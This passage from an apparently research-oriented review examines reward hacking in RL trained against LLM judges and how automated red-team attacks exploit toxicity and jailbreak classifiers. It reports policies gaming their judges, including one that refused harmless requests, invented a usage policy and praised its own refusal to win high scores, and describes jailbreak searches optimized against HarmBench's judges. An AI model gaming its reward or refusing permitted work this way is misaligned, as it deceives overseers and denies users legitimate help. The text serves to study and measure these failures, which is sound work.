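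The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria. Between 15% and 28% of its new credits were wrong, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues also evaluated the medical runs on HealthBench, an independent benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge's own score kept rising to the end or very near it, so no one could have used that score alone to decide when to stop training.

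In this case, optimization made the judge's errors more common but hardly changed their kinds. The judge marked a criterion with several parts as met when the reply covered only some of them, counted something the reply had never stated, or accepted a mention of the right topic as the specific claim. The mix of errors was nearly the same for the two judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many. An audit before training could have identified the kinds of error, but not how common they would become.

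An accurate judge can still apply a bad rubric. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel models preferred the trained policy's replies on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding, so the trained policy wrote longer replies with more false claims. The panel is only a rough stand-in for people. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once per configuration, so the results may reflect chance differences between runs.

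*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds chosen biases to a rubric judge. Because researchers know in advance which weakness the policy can exploit, they can test whether a detector flags the exploitation when it starts.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

A gold standard is useful only as long as optimization doesn't make it unreliable too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, followed the 2022 design with newer models. GPT-OSS-120B was the gold judge, and its scores were used to train smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first.

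Policies trained against non-reasoning judges repeated the 2022 pattern. The training judge's scores reached the maximum while the gold judge's scores collapsed. A larger training judge delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge helped. With reasoning models of 4 and 8 billion parameters as training judges, the gold judge's scores rose too, so the problem appeared solved by the scores alone.

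Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one such policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same trick in all of them. The policy refused a harmless request, cited a made-up usage policy forbidding it, and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave these replies high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, above several much stronger models. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general prompts. Policies trained from two other base models did less well on the benchmark, so the trick didn't always transfer.

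The judges' test accuracy would not have predicted these results. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 on agreement with the gold judge, slightly above the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 85.9. Yet optimizing against the larger judge led to a collapse in gold scores, while optimizing against the smaller one led to a misleading rise. The rise also depended on training the reasoning judges on the gold judge's written reasoning. Judges that learned to reason without it led to the usual collapse. The judges trained on that reasoning plausibly learned the gold judge's blind spots too, so exploits that worked against them also worked against the gold judge.

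*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured success separately from the reward by using school mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with the correct one. A small Qwen model generated solutions, judged them without seeing the correct answers, and trained on its own verdicts. The share of solutions it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, the inflation in the judge's verdicts disappeared.

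Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. After training, a Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. In one run, a rule that required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree still passed 55% of the wrong answers. If the three had erred independently, it would have passed about 47%. The rule failed mostly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers, and partly because the judges made some of the same mistakes.

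Changing the order of the judge's steps helped far more than adding judges. A judge told only to recompute the solution accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, while a judge that had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one accepted 1.2%.

Much of the gap arose because Zhou deliberately suppressed the policy's reasoning to make it bad at the task. If a share $q$ of answers is correct, the judge's acceptance rate can exceed $q$ by at most $1 - q$, because only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted. When the policy reasoned normally, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap was 9 percentage points instead of 74.

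### Gibberish with a high score

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, studied how useless a reward model's highest-scoring text can be. They trained attackers by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, using only the scores from a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. The attackers produced meaningless text made up of repeated fragments and scraps of different languages. This text received a mean score of 33.6 with one version of the method and 43.8 with another, while reference answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.5.

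All 800 texts from the second version outscored the reference answers to their prompts. Random text averaged −3.4 and never outscored the reference answer. Strange input alone therefore didn't earn a high score, and the search had to find the rare strange inputs that scored well.

Zhang and colleagues measure success with the same reward model they optimized against, so their success rate is circular in form. This is harmless here because their claim is about the reward model itself. They set out to find cases where it fails by giving gibberish a high score, and readers can recognize such cases at a glance. In red teaming, however, the claim is about the target model, and a high score for a harmless reply is not evidence about that model.

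### New questions, same judge

Researchers often test models on unseen data to guard against memorization of the training questions, but this doesn't protect against a flawed judge if the same judge scores the new test. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a clear example that Su found by accident.

Su trained four models with four mixtures of rewards each. In one of the 16 runs, a small Qwen model was trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o supplied the reward by comparing each answer with the correct one. Around step 400, the model's score on SimpleQA, a question set it was not trained on, began to rise from about 5% and soon reached 95%. GPT-4o also graded the SimpleQA answers.

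On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o marked 5.3% of the model's answers correct before training and 31.3% at the end, while the share that contained the correct answer fell from 8.0% to 6.7%. (Su doesn't explain why the 31.3% is so much lower than the 95% on the training curve.) The model had learned a layout of headings, bold type and sections of supposed context that made GPT-4o accept wrong answers, but it had learned no new facts.

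Grading the same answers five times gave almost the same result each time, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. But repeated grading detects only random error, and this error was systematic. When GPT-4o reformatted the untrained model's answers without changing their content, the grade it gave them rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The bias was therefore present before training, and one run happened to exploit it.

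The other 15 runs looked normal, and the problem didn't return in later runs after Su replaced the long grading prompt with a very short one. So a shared judge doesn't guarantee inflated scores. But if Su had treated the new questions as an independent test, the one bad run would have looked like the best of the sixteen. The correct answers revealed the problem because they came from outside the optimization loop.

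### Debate as a remedy

In all these experiments, the judge evaluates output that the policy has learned to make convincing, and no opponent challenges it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added an opponent in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward). A Gemini model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the same model, acting as a critic, argued that each solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini judge read both and gave a verdict. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the outcome.

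Without the critic, the judge's verdicts grew less related to the truth, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. With the critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a policy rewarded directly by the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because people without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

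The critic exploited the judge as well. In early trials without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time because the judge preferred long text. A 150-word limit prevented this but left less room for real objections. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters to insist on catastrophic flaws. Kenton and colleagues also cite a concurrent study in which debate raised accuracy but exploitation of the judge got worse. A red team could adapt debate by having a second model argue that a flagged reply is harmless, but so far the evidence comes only from mathematics.

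### How far the parallel with red teaming goes

A steered attack has the same main parts as these experiments. The scorer is the proxy, the search optimizes against it, and a careful human reading could serve as the hidden gold standard. The setups also differ in ways that affect which results carry over.

In the reward-model experiments, the policy writes the text that is scored. An attacker writes prompts, and the text scored is usually the reply of a target model whose weights don't change. The attacker can therefore exploit only the scorer errors that the target's replies can trigger. A chatbot that answers in ordinary sentences is unlikely to produce the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since Casper and colleagues' attacker drew out toxic text that their classifier mislabeled as false. The protection is also weaker when a judge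 scores the whole conversation, because that includes the attacker's own words.

KL divergence can also be calculated for an attack that keeps the best of 392 replies to a fixed request. This is best-of-n sampling, and its divergence is 4.97 nats. If an attack instead samples until the scorer accepts a reply, and each try has a chance $a$ of acceptance, the divergence of the accepted reply is $-\log a$. For a chance of one in 200 this is 5.3 nats, however many tries it took. This agrees with the earlier result that, for a single behavior, extra tries don't change the precision of the first accepted reply, so there is no reason to expect precision to peak and then decline in such a search.

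Attacks that rewrite the prompt have no measure of optimization comparable to the KL divergence that Gao and colleagues used. Perez and colleagues penalized their attacker for drifting from its starting point, but the penalty applied to its questions, not to the chatbot's replies. The size of a change to a prompt doesn't reliably predict its effect, since a small change can alter the replies completely and a large one can leave them as harmless as before. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence even to compare their own two methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for similar results. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. The formulas and coefficients from Gao and colleagues therefore give no way to calculate when a given attack has gone too far.

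The two fields also report different quantities. A gold curve shows the average quality of a policy's replies, which falls when bad replies replace good ones. An ASR often counts a behavior as broken if any attempt passes a threshold. If researchers save every output and have people check them all, the number of behaviors with confirmed harm cannot fall as the search continues, because earlier finds still count. But the share of accepted replies that are harmful can fall, and so can the harm per prompt that an attacker elicits by the end of its training. To test for overoptimization in red teaming, researchers would have to plot one of these two measures against the length of the search.

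A developer who wants to know whether a model can be made to give a certain kind of dangerous help needs only one confirmed reply, even among a thousand false alarms. A policy trained against a reward model, by contrast, would be useless if only one in a thousand of its replies were good. Overoptimization can therefore make an attack's published success rate unreliable as a measure of how often the attack works, while the attack remains valuable to someone willing to read its output.

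The results that carry over best to attacks don't depend on the training method. A rising score from a reward model or a harm classifier doesn't show whether the scorer is wrong. Testing on new prompts with the same scorer doesn't fix this, because an attack with a high ASR on unseen behaviors may be exploiting scorer errors that also occur on those behaviors. A scorer from another model family is a better check, but scorers from several families accepted Zhou's wrong answers and the invented usage policies. Zhou's limit on the gap also applies if harmful replies take the place of correct answers. On a single-reply test, a scorer can overstate the success rate by no more than the share of replies that aren't harmful, which is at most 20 percentage points if the target complies 80% of the time and up to 99 points if it complies 1% of the time.

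The size of the inflation does not carry over to red teaming, and its direction there is uncertain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, concludes that judges err mostly by accepting answers they should reject. But accepting meant judging an answer good in those studies, whereas a red-teaming scorer accepts a reply by calling it harmful. A judge that is too generous about the quality of a medical answer may be either too quick or too slow to call a reply dangerous. Zhou's best remedy, having the judge solve a mathematics problem before grading an answer to it, is also hard to transfer because there is no single correct answer to work out before deciding whether a reply does harm.

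## Red-team models trained on toxicity classifiers and checked by a second one

In three red-teaming studies from 2024, researchers optimized attacks against a classifier for toxic or unsafe text, then scored some of the results with a second classifier. The models they used, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, are long out of date, but newer red-team models still follow the same designs. The second classifier had a different role in each study, which affected the errors researchers found.

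### An attacker rewarded for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, wanted to stop trained attackers from settling on a single theme, as the 2022 attacker had done with its questions about being invisible. Their attacker $\pi$ was a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. It read a few example instructions $z$ and wrote a prompt $x$, and the target model replied with $y$. Training raised the average of

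$$R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

Here $R(y)$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic. The second term is a KL penalty, the third rewards randomness, and the $B_i$ reward prompts that differ in wording or meaning from the attacker's earlier prompts.

In most of the experiments, $R$ came from a RoBERTa model (a small, older language model) fine-tuned to detect hate speech. The main result used the same $R$ to measure the share of replies that scored above a toxicity threshold. Hong and colleagues based the length of training on how long the first method took to keep its average reward above 0.9 for ten epochs, so at least one attacker had pushed the classifier close to its maximum. The novelty terms keep an attacker from repeating one trick, but they reward a new way of fooling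 the classifier as much as a new way of provoking the target.

### Correlations of 0.95 and 0.92

In an appendix, Hong and colleagues checked whether the attacker had overfitted to the RoBERTa classifier, using replies from the 7-billion-parameter chatbot Dolly. RoBERTa's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with those of a classifier from the company Unitary and 0.92 with those of a classifier based on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. Hong and colleagues concluded from this that the attacker had not overfitted to a single classifier.

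GPT-4 would not give probabilities, so they had it label 3,000 replies from each attack method as toxic or not toxic. They describe RoBERTa's precision, recall and F1 score (a combination of the two) against these labels as "near one", and report a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94. A precision of 0.71 is already some way from one, and the counts they print imply a lower figure still:

| | RoBERTa: toxic | RoBERTa: not toxic | Total |
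|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: toxic | 23.6% | 3.6% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4: not toxic | 20.9% | 52.0% | 72.9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 55.6% | 100.1% |

The table's percentages total more than 100% because of rounding. RoBERTa marked 44.5% of the replies as toxic, GPT-4 marked 27.2%, and both marked 23.6%. Precision is therefore 23.6/44.5, or 0.53, and recall is 23.6/27.2, or 0.87. The reported precision and recall instead match 52.0/72.9 (0.71) and 52.0/55.6 (0.94). These ratios measure agreement on non-toxic replies, so Hong and colleagues probably calculated precision and recall for the wrong class.

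If GPT-4's labels are taken as correct, almost half of the replies counted as successes were false positives, and the toxicity rate falls from 44.5% to 27.2%. GPT-4's instructions defined toxicity broadly, including impolite or scary text and anything that could make someone uncomfortable. The two models agreed on about 76% of replies, but given how often each labeled a reply toxic, they would have agreed on about 53% by chance.

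GPT-4 also makes labeling errors, so 0.53 doesn't measure precision against human judgment. The counts combine all the attack methods, so they don't establish whether the attacker overfitted.

### What a high correlation can hide

The correlation covers all the replies in the experiment, including those from early in training and from methods that involved no training, so it can hide a disagreement that appears only late in training. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack produces 40,000 replies, and both classifiers score 20,000 of them 0 and another 19,000 of them 1. By the end of training, the attacker exploits a flaw in the reward classifier, which scores the last 1,000 replies 1 while the second classifier scores them 0. The correlation over the whole run is still 0.95, even though the finished attacker's success rate is 100% by the reward classifier and 0% by the second.

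Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If a second classifier always gave exactly half the first one's score, the correlation would be 1, but the second classifier's scores would never exceed the usual threshold of 0.5. Two classifiers can therefore rank replies alike and still produce very different success rates.

Two classifiers may also agree because they learned from the same labels. In a toxicity experiment, Casper and colleagues had an existing classifier label outputs of GPT-2 XL, trained new classifiers on those labels, and used the new ones to reward an attacker. They then graded the attack with the existing classifier, as a stand-in for human judgment. It marked less than 1% of the model's ordinary outputs as toxic, but 31% of those that the attacker elicited. This shows that the attack wasn't exploiting only the new classifiers' own flaws. But the new classifiers had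 learned the existing classifier's mistakes as correct answers, so grading with the existing classifier can't reveal them.

A more informative check is to take only the replies that the reward classifier accepted and track, during training, the share that the second classifier also accepts. In the invented example, that share would drop from 100% to zero. Hong and colleagues had the scores to plot this curve for the Unitary and ToxiGen classifiers, but they give only the overall correlations in their appendix.

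### Confused replies about cats

For their hardest target, Llama 2 7B Chat, Hong and colleagues switched to the ToxiGen classifier because Meta had used it to evaluate Llama 2. Meta had reported 0% toxic replies on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset. The novelty-seeking red-team model found 196 prompts whose replies counted as toxic.

In one of these cases, the attacker asked how to find out whether a cat was a good friend. Llama 2 answered that cats cannot be friends with humans because they aren't sentient and lack the necessary emotional intelligence. The classifier gave this reply a toxicity score of 0.99. It gave 0.94 to a reply telling the user that a language model cannot become a doctor, and 0.91 to one claiming that dogs and cats cannot live in the same house. These replies are wrong or unhelpful, but hardly toxic. Other cases are less clear. One reply, which scored 0.88, denied that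 a Chinese cook has a personal life, which some readers would find offensive.

The replies come from an instruction meant to make Llama 2 safer. Its system prompt included an instruction to explain why a question made no sense instead of giving a wrong answer, and Llama 2 applied this to sensible questions. The classifier's mistake plausibly comes from ToxiGen, which contains a lot of implicit hate speech. Such speech often denies that some group of people has normal abilities or feelings, and a sentence that denies them to cats has the same form.

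Hong and colleagues don't report how many of the 196 replies a person would call toxic. They chose the printed examples to illustrate the attack's success, yet most are confused corrections of harmless questions, so the true number may be small. The earlier check against other classifiers couldn't have revealed the problem, because it used only Dolly's replies. In that check, the ToxiGen classifier was part of the evidence that RoBERTa was reliable.

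Sixteen people also spent five minutes each trying to provoke Llama 2, and none of their 100 test cases produced a score above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that automated red teaming is strong. But the people were trying to get toxic text, while the automated attacker earned its reward for anything the classifier mislabeled. The number of attempts also matters. If the attacker wrote about 40,000 prompts, as in the earlier experiments with the set-up used here, its success rate was about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time.

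### Refusals that scored as toxic

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, found a clearer exploit on the same target. They trained their attacker as a GFlowNet, a method that aims to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of looking for the single best prompt. The reward was

$$R(x) = \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p(\text{toxic} \mid x, y)\big]\right)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

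The first factor came from the classifier's toxicity score, averaged over five replies, and the second favored prompts that sounded natural. In a second stage, the researchers collected the prompts that had scored well and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the attacker on them. They therefore used the same classifier to supply the reward, select the second-stage data, and measure the final toxicity rate.

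When Lee, Kim and colleagues used RoBERTa as the reward classifier against Llama 2, the attacker learned to make requests that Llama 2 refused. Three of the four printed examples ask for ways to hurt or kill people with made-up names, and the fourth asks for a video about Nazis. Llama 2 refused each request and named what it would not help with. RoBERTa gave the refusals toxicity scores of 0.72 to 0.96. Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta built to check prompts and replies against a safety policy, gave them at most 0.02.

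The settings heavily rewarded such errors. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first factor is roughly the toxicity score to the tenth power. A score of 0.96 becomes 0.66 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.001, so a refusal that RoBERTa scored at 0.96 received hundreds of times the reward of a borderline reply. Llama Guard's score of 0.02 reduces the same refusal's reward to almost nothing.

Two other training methods also exploited RoBERTa when the target was Llama 2 or Gemma 2B, so the problem wasn't specific to GFlowNets. It did depend on the target model. Lee, Kim and colleagues kept RoBERTa for GPT-2 and Dolly, which had no safety training and gave toxic replies easily. Llama 2 and Gemma rarely gave toxic replies, so it was easier to earn the reward by eliciting refusals that contained alarming words.

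A second hate-speech classifier might also have labeled these refusals hateful. They contain words about torture or extermination, and a classifier can learn to give such words a high score even when the sentence is a refusal. Two classifiers that do this would have highly correlated scores and make the same mistake. Llama Guard caught the error because it assesses whether a reply breaks a safety policy, not whether it contains hateful language.

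After this discovery, Lee, Kim and colleagues used Llama Guard for both training and evaluation on every safety-trained target. This removed the known exploit, and their printed examples suggest that the new attacks did elicit harmful replies. But the evaluation was circular again. RoBERTa's flaw was discovered only because the results were checked with a classifier outside the training loop, and no such classifier was used to check for flaws in Llama Guard. The finished attacker had a toxicity rate of 85% on Gemma 2B, as graded by Llama Guard.

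The prompts from the Gemma attack also produced measured toxicity rates of 23% to 77% on ten other models. This is good evidence that the prompts don't depend on a quirk of one target. It is weaker evidence about the scorer, because Llama Guard graded these replies too.

### An independent classifier, planned from the start

Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, expected their attack to overfit and chose a separate classifier for the evaluation in advance. The target model and the classifier that guided the search were both 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's LaMDA. They graded the replies with an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA classifier, which was trained on crowd workers' safety ratings and was over 90% accurate on validation examples. They also scored the replies with Perspective, Google's public tool for detecting toxic comments.

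Wichers and colleagues work backwards through the classifier and the target model to calculate how a small change to each word of the prompt would change the classifier's score, rather than using an attacker model that learns by trial and error. If the classifier reads both the prompt and the reply, a change in the prompt can affect the score by making the target reply differently, which is what a red team wants, or by affecting the classifier directly while the reply stays harmless. They found cases where the reply stayed harmless, so they tested a variant in which the classifier saw only the reply, with the word "Hi" in place of the prompt. Another variant added a penalty for unrealistic prompts.

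They produced 200 prompts with each method and counted the share that were unique and drew an unsafe reply:

| Method | Training classifier (prompt and reply) | Independent classifier (prompt and reply) | Independent classifier (reply only) | Perspective (reply only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | 71% | 33% | 12% | 14% |
| With realism penalty | 94% | 86% | 62% | 61% |
| Steered by the reply only | 24% | 42% | 57% | 21% |
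| Reinforcement learning, after the 2022 method | 10% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Human-written prompts | 1% | 3% | 4% | 8% |

The training classifier labeled the basic attack successful on 142 of its 200 prompts. The independent classifier did so on only 66, so it must have rejected at least 76 of the 142, more than half. Some of the rejected replies were clearly harmless, such as a fragment of web-page code.

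The two classifiers also rank the methods differently. The training classifier puts the basic attack ahead of the one steered only by the reply, at 71% to 24%. The independent classifier reverses the order, and by a wide margin when it scores only the replies. A researcher who compared these two methods with the training classifier alone would have picked the worse one.

Wichers and colleagues conclude that the reply-only variant overfitted least, since it did better under the independent classifier than under the training one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this variant optimized the training classifier's score for the reply alone, while the 24% is based on that classifier's scores for the prompt and reply together. The table doesn't include the training classifier's result for the reply alone.

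The attack with the realism penalty shows that strongly optimized attacks can still succeed under an independent classifier. Its rate was the highest under the training classifier, at 94%, and fell only to 86% under the second. The drop to 62% when the classifier scored only the reply is hard to interpret. This method's prompts were very toxic, which may have raised the scores of harmless replies when the prompt was included. But a reply that agrees with a racist remark can look harmless without the remark, so scoring the reply alone can miss real harm.

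The independent classifier shared at least one weakness with the training classifier. Both belonged to the LaMDA family, which had learned mostly from English text, and some of the attacks were in German. One variant fine-tuned a model to write the prompts, and that model wrote all of them in German. The success rate was 24% when the independent classifier scored the replies to these prompts as written, and 19% after translation into English. Wichers and colleagues reported the lower figure.

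The independent classifier also missed some harmful replies, which put names or words in triple parentheses, an antisemitic symbol. Wichers and colleagues recognized the symbol and counted these replies as unsafe. No person checked whether the other replies were harmful, because the paper's human ratings cover only how coherent and how toxic the prompts were.

### Red-team training in 2025 and 2026

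Later work does not always use separate scorers. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) built on the GFlowNet method and used a newer version of Llama Guard as both reward and grader in their main experiments. They periodically fine-tuned the target to refuse the prompts that had scored well so far, then restarted the attacker so that it had to find new attacks. Targets fine-tuned on all the collected prompts resisted 99.7% of attacks on average, compared with 91.0% for targets fine-tuned on prompts from the older method.

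In Yun and colleagues' study, a target counts as resisting an attack if Llama Guard 2 gives the exchange a probability of harm below 0.5. Harm that Llama Guard 2 doesn't detect therefore earns the attacker no reward, adds nothing to the training data and doesn't count against the target in the final evaluation. The 99.7% is evidence that the target now rarely triggers Llama Guard 2, but a different grader would be needed to test whether the target is also safer.

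*RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for trained red-team models, swaps in another hate-speech classifier to show that its framework doesn't depend on the choice of classifier. This shows that the method can work with either one, but a test for overfitting would use the second classifier to score the outputs found with the first.

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) separates the attack objective from the success metric. It trains an attacker for multi-turn conversations, identifies exploitation of the reward model as a basic risk, and uses GPT-4o as a separate judge at test time. The researchers also had people evaluate outputs and found substantial agreement with the automated scores. They consider this strong evidence that the attacker learned real strategies. The strength of that evidence depends on whether agreement was as high on the successes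 as on the easy failures, because high overall agreement can hide disagreement about the successes.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a paper from NVIDIA, went further by changing both the scorer and the goals between training and testing. During training, a language-model judge rewarded the attacker according to rubrics for goals such as insults and threats. The researchers then tested the attacker on six new kinds of goal, including malware and computer code that calls for nonexistent software packages. They scored these tests with detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool. The detectors look for patterns in the text and were not used in training.

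| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar goals, larger judge with the same rubrics | 33.9% | 85% |
| New goals, garak detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The gain is 51 percentage points in the first row and 8.5 in the second. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new goals. An attacker that had learned only to exploit the rubric judge would not be expected to improve under the detectors, so this one probably learned some real attack skill. The difference between the two gains doesn't measure the judge's inflation, because the new goals may be harder. Every attacker scored zero on some of them because the program that prepared the prompts had changed the goal into something the detector didn't test for. On some of the new goals, success also peaked earlier in training than on the familiar ones. The researchers suspect overfitting to the training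 goals, though overfitting to the judge would produce the same pattern.

The detectors are exploitable too. In earlier trials, the NVIDIA team used a detector as the reward and saw more reward hacking than with the rubric judge. Their malware detector checked for any computer code in the reply, which is a precise test but can be a poor measure of harm. In one example counted as a success, the attacker asked for a simple network-monitoring script, and the target wrote a basic one with a warning to use it only with permission.

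The financial-services red team provides the best evidence on whether agreement between scorers is meaningful. Liu and colleagues compared their reward judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with several cheaper models on a large set of recorded attacks. Laya, a small classifier trained on Opus's labels, agreed with Opus on 92.3% of the attacks. A commercial model called Jev agreed on only 80.3%, mainly because it rejected about a third of the attacks that Opus counted as successful.

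Laya's higher agreement with Opus doesn't show that it is a better check than Jev, because some of Jev's disagreements corrected Opus's mistakes. When Liu and colleagues gave Jev the 274 wins that one of them had found to be false, it rejected 223 (81%), a much higher rate than for wins overall. The test doesn't show how many real successes Jev also rejects. Liu and colleagues didn't report the same test for Laya, which had learned to reproduce Opus's labels, including the wrong ones.

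## Jailbreak searches steered and graded by a benchmark's own judge

Toxicity classifiers rate how offensive or unsafe a text is in general, while a jailbreak benchmark has to measure whether a reply carries out one particular harmful request. HarmBench's designers expected researchers to optimize against its shared judge and made rules to prevent it. Some researchers later used the judge as an attack objective anyway, and their results allow a few direct comparisons between a judge that steered an attack and one that did not.

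### HarmBench's rules and its two classifiers

Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers measured success with the same metric their attacks optimized, and warned that this "can lead to substantial gaming". They name PAIR and TAP, two attacks from 2023. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to a judge's ratings. TAP does this along many branches at once and drops the unpromising ones. The judge that guided each attack also determined its published success rate.

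HarmBench's rules forbid optimizing directly on its main classifier. Researchers may tune their methods on 100 of the 510 behaviors and must keep the other 410 for testing. If an attack has to check its own success as it runs, it should use a second classifier that HarmBench supplies for this purpose, or one from the attack's designers.

Mazeika and colleagues also proposed three tests that a classifier should pass before anyone uses it to grade attacks. They use replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful replies to a different request. A simple check for refusal phrases classified only 28% of the harmless paragraphs correctly, since most harmless text contains no refusal. GPT-4 with PAIR's instructions classified all of those correctly but counted 21% of the harmful replies to a different request as successes, so an attack steered by that judge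 could be scored as successful for producing harmful text that ignores the request. HarmBench's main classifier wrongly counted 2% of the harmless paragraphs and 6.6% of the harmful replies to a different request as successes. Passing these tests rules out some obvious weaknesses, but none of the test cases came from a search for the classifier's mistakes.

The main classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers generated at least 10,000 replies, had both models classify them, and added the disagreements to the training data. The finished classifier agreed with human labels on 93.2% of about 600 replies. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned GPT-4's instructions on the same replies. The replies also came from attacks that were not optimized against this classifier. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*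 (2026) tested the classifier on newer attack outputs and found 82% agreement with human labels in one setting and 90% in another. It was still the most accurate of the judges compared.

HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the behavior as a success, even if the code in the reply doesn't run. This separates a model's willingness to help from its ability, so even an attack success rate with no grading errors would not measure how much usable help an attacker gets.

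The second classifier, meant for use inside attacks, is a Mistral 7B model trained on half of the main classifier's data. On the human-labeled replies, the main classifier made 41 errors and the second made 51, with 26 in common. If the errors had been independent, only three or four would have coincided. The main classifier repeated about half of the second one's errors, so regrading with it would let roughly half of them through. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two are distinct enough for the main classifier to remain a valid grader of attacks steered by the second. The paper also gives the second classifier's agreement with people as 88.6%, which would mean about 69 errors instead of 51, of which the main classifier would have repeated 38%. These counts mix missed harm with false positives, and the overlap might be different for the false positives that an attack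 search seeks out.

PAIR and TAP provide a rough test of how much a held-out grader changes the result. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected published success rates for both attacks, some from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, and some from HarmBench with its main classifier:

| Target model | PAIR, GPT-4 judge | PAIR, HarmBench | TAP, GPT-4 judge | TAP, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
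| Vicuna | 72% | 65.5% | 100% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 51.5% | 84% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 38.5% | 84% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 7.5% | 0% | 5.5% |

TAP's rates fell by a third or more on three of the targets, while PAIR's hardly changed. The table can't isolate the judge's effect, because the requests and some of the model versions also changed (the Vicuna model was larger in the first set of results). Still, the results suggest that circular scoring doesn't inflate every attack equally, and it may not have inflated PAIR's results at all. TAP's judge may have had more chances to be wrong because TAP tries more candidates, which could explain the difference.

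### The same judge as reward and grader

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, used HarmBench's classifiers as attack objectives. They modified two existing attacks, GCG and PGD, which search for strings of characters to add to a harmful request. Both attacks originally tried to make the target model begin its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement. Models often produced the phrase and then continued harmlessly, so an attack could do better on this objective without making the replies more harmful. Geisler and colleagues replaced the objective with a judge's score for the reply the model wrote.

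HarmBench's classifiers answer "yes" or "no" to whether a reply carries out the behavior. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probability that the judge gives to "yes" and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the probability of its most likely other answer, the reward works out to

$$\text{Reward} = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{other}}}$$

The reward passes 0.5 exactly where the judge's answer changes to "yes", which is also where the benchmark starts counting a success. The attack searches for the added text that gives the highest average reward over the target's possible replies. This would maximize the probability of harm if the judge's score were the true probability that a reply is harmful, which Geisler and colleagues state as an assumption. But that assumption would have to hold for the replies that the search favors, not just for replies in general.

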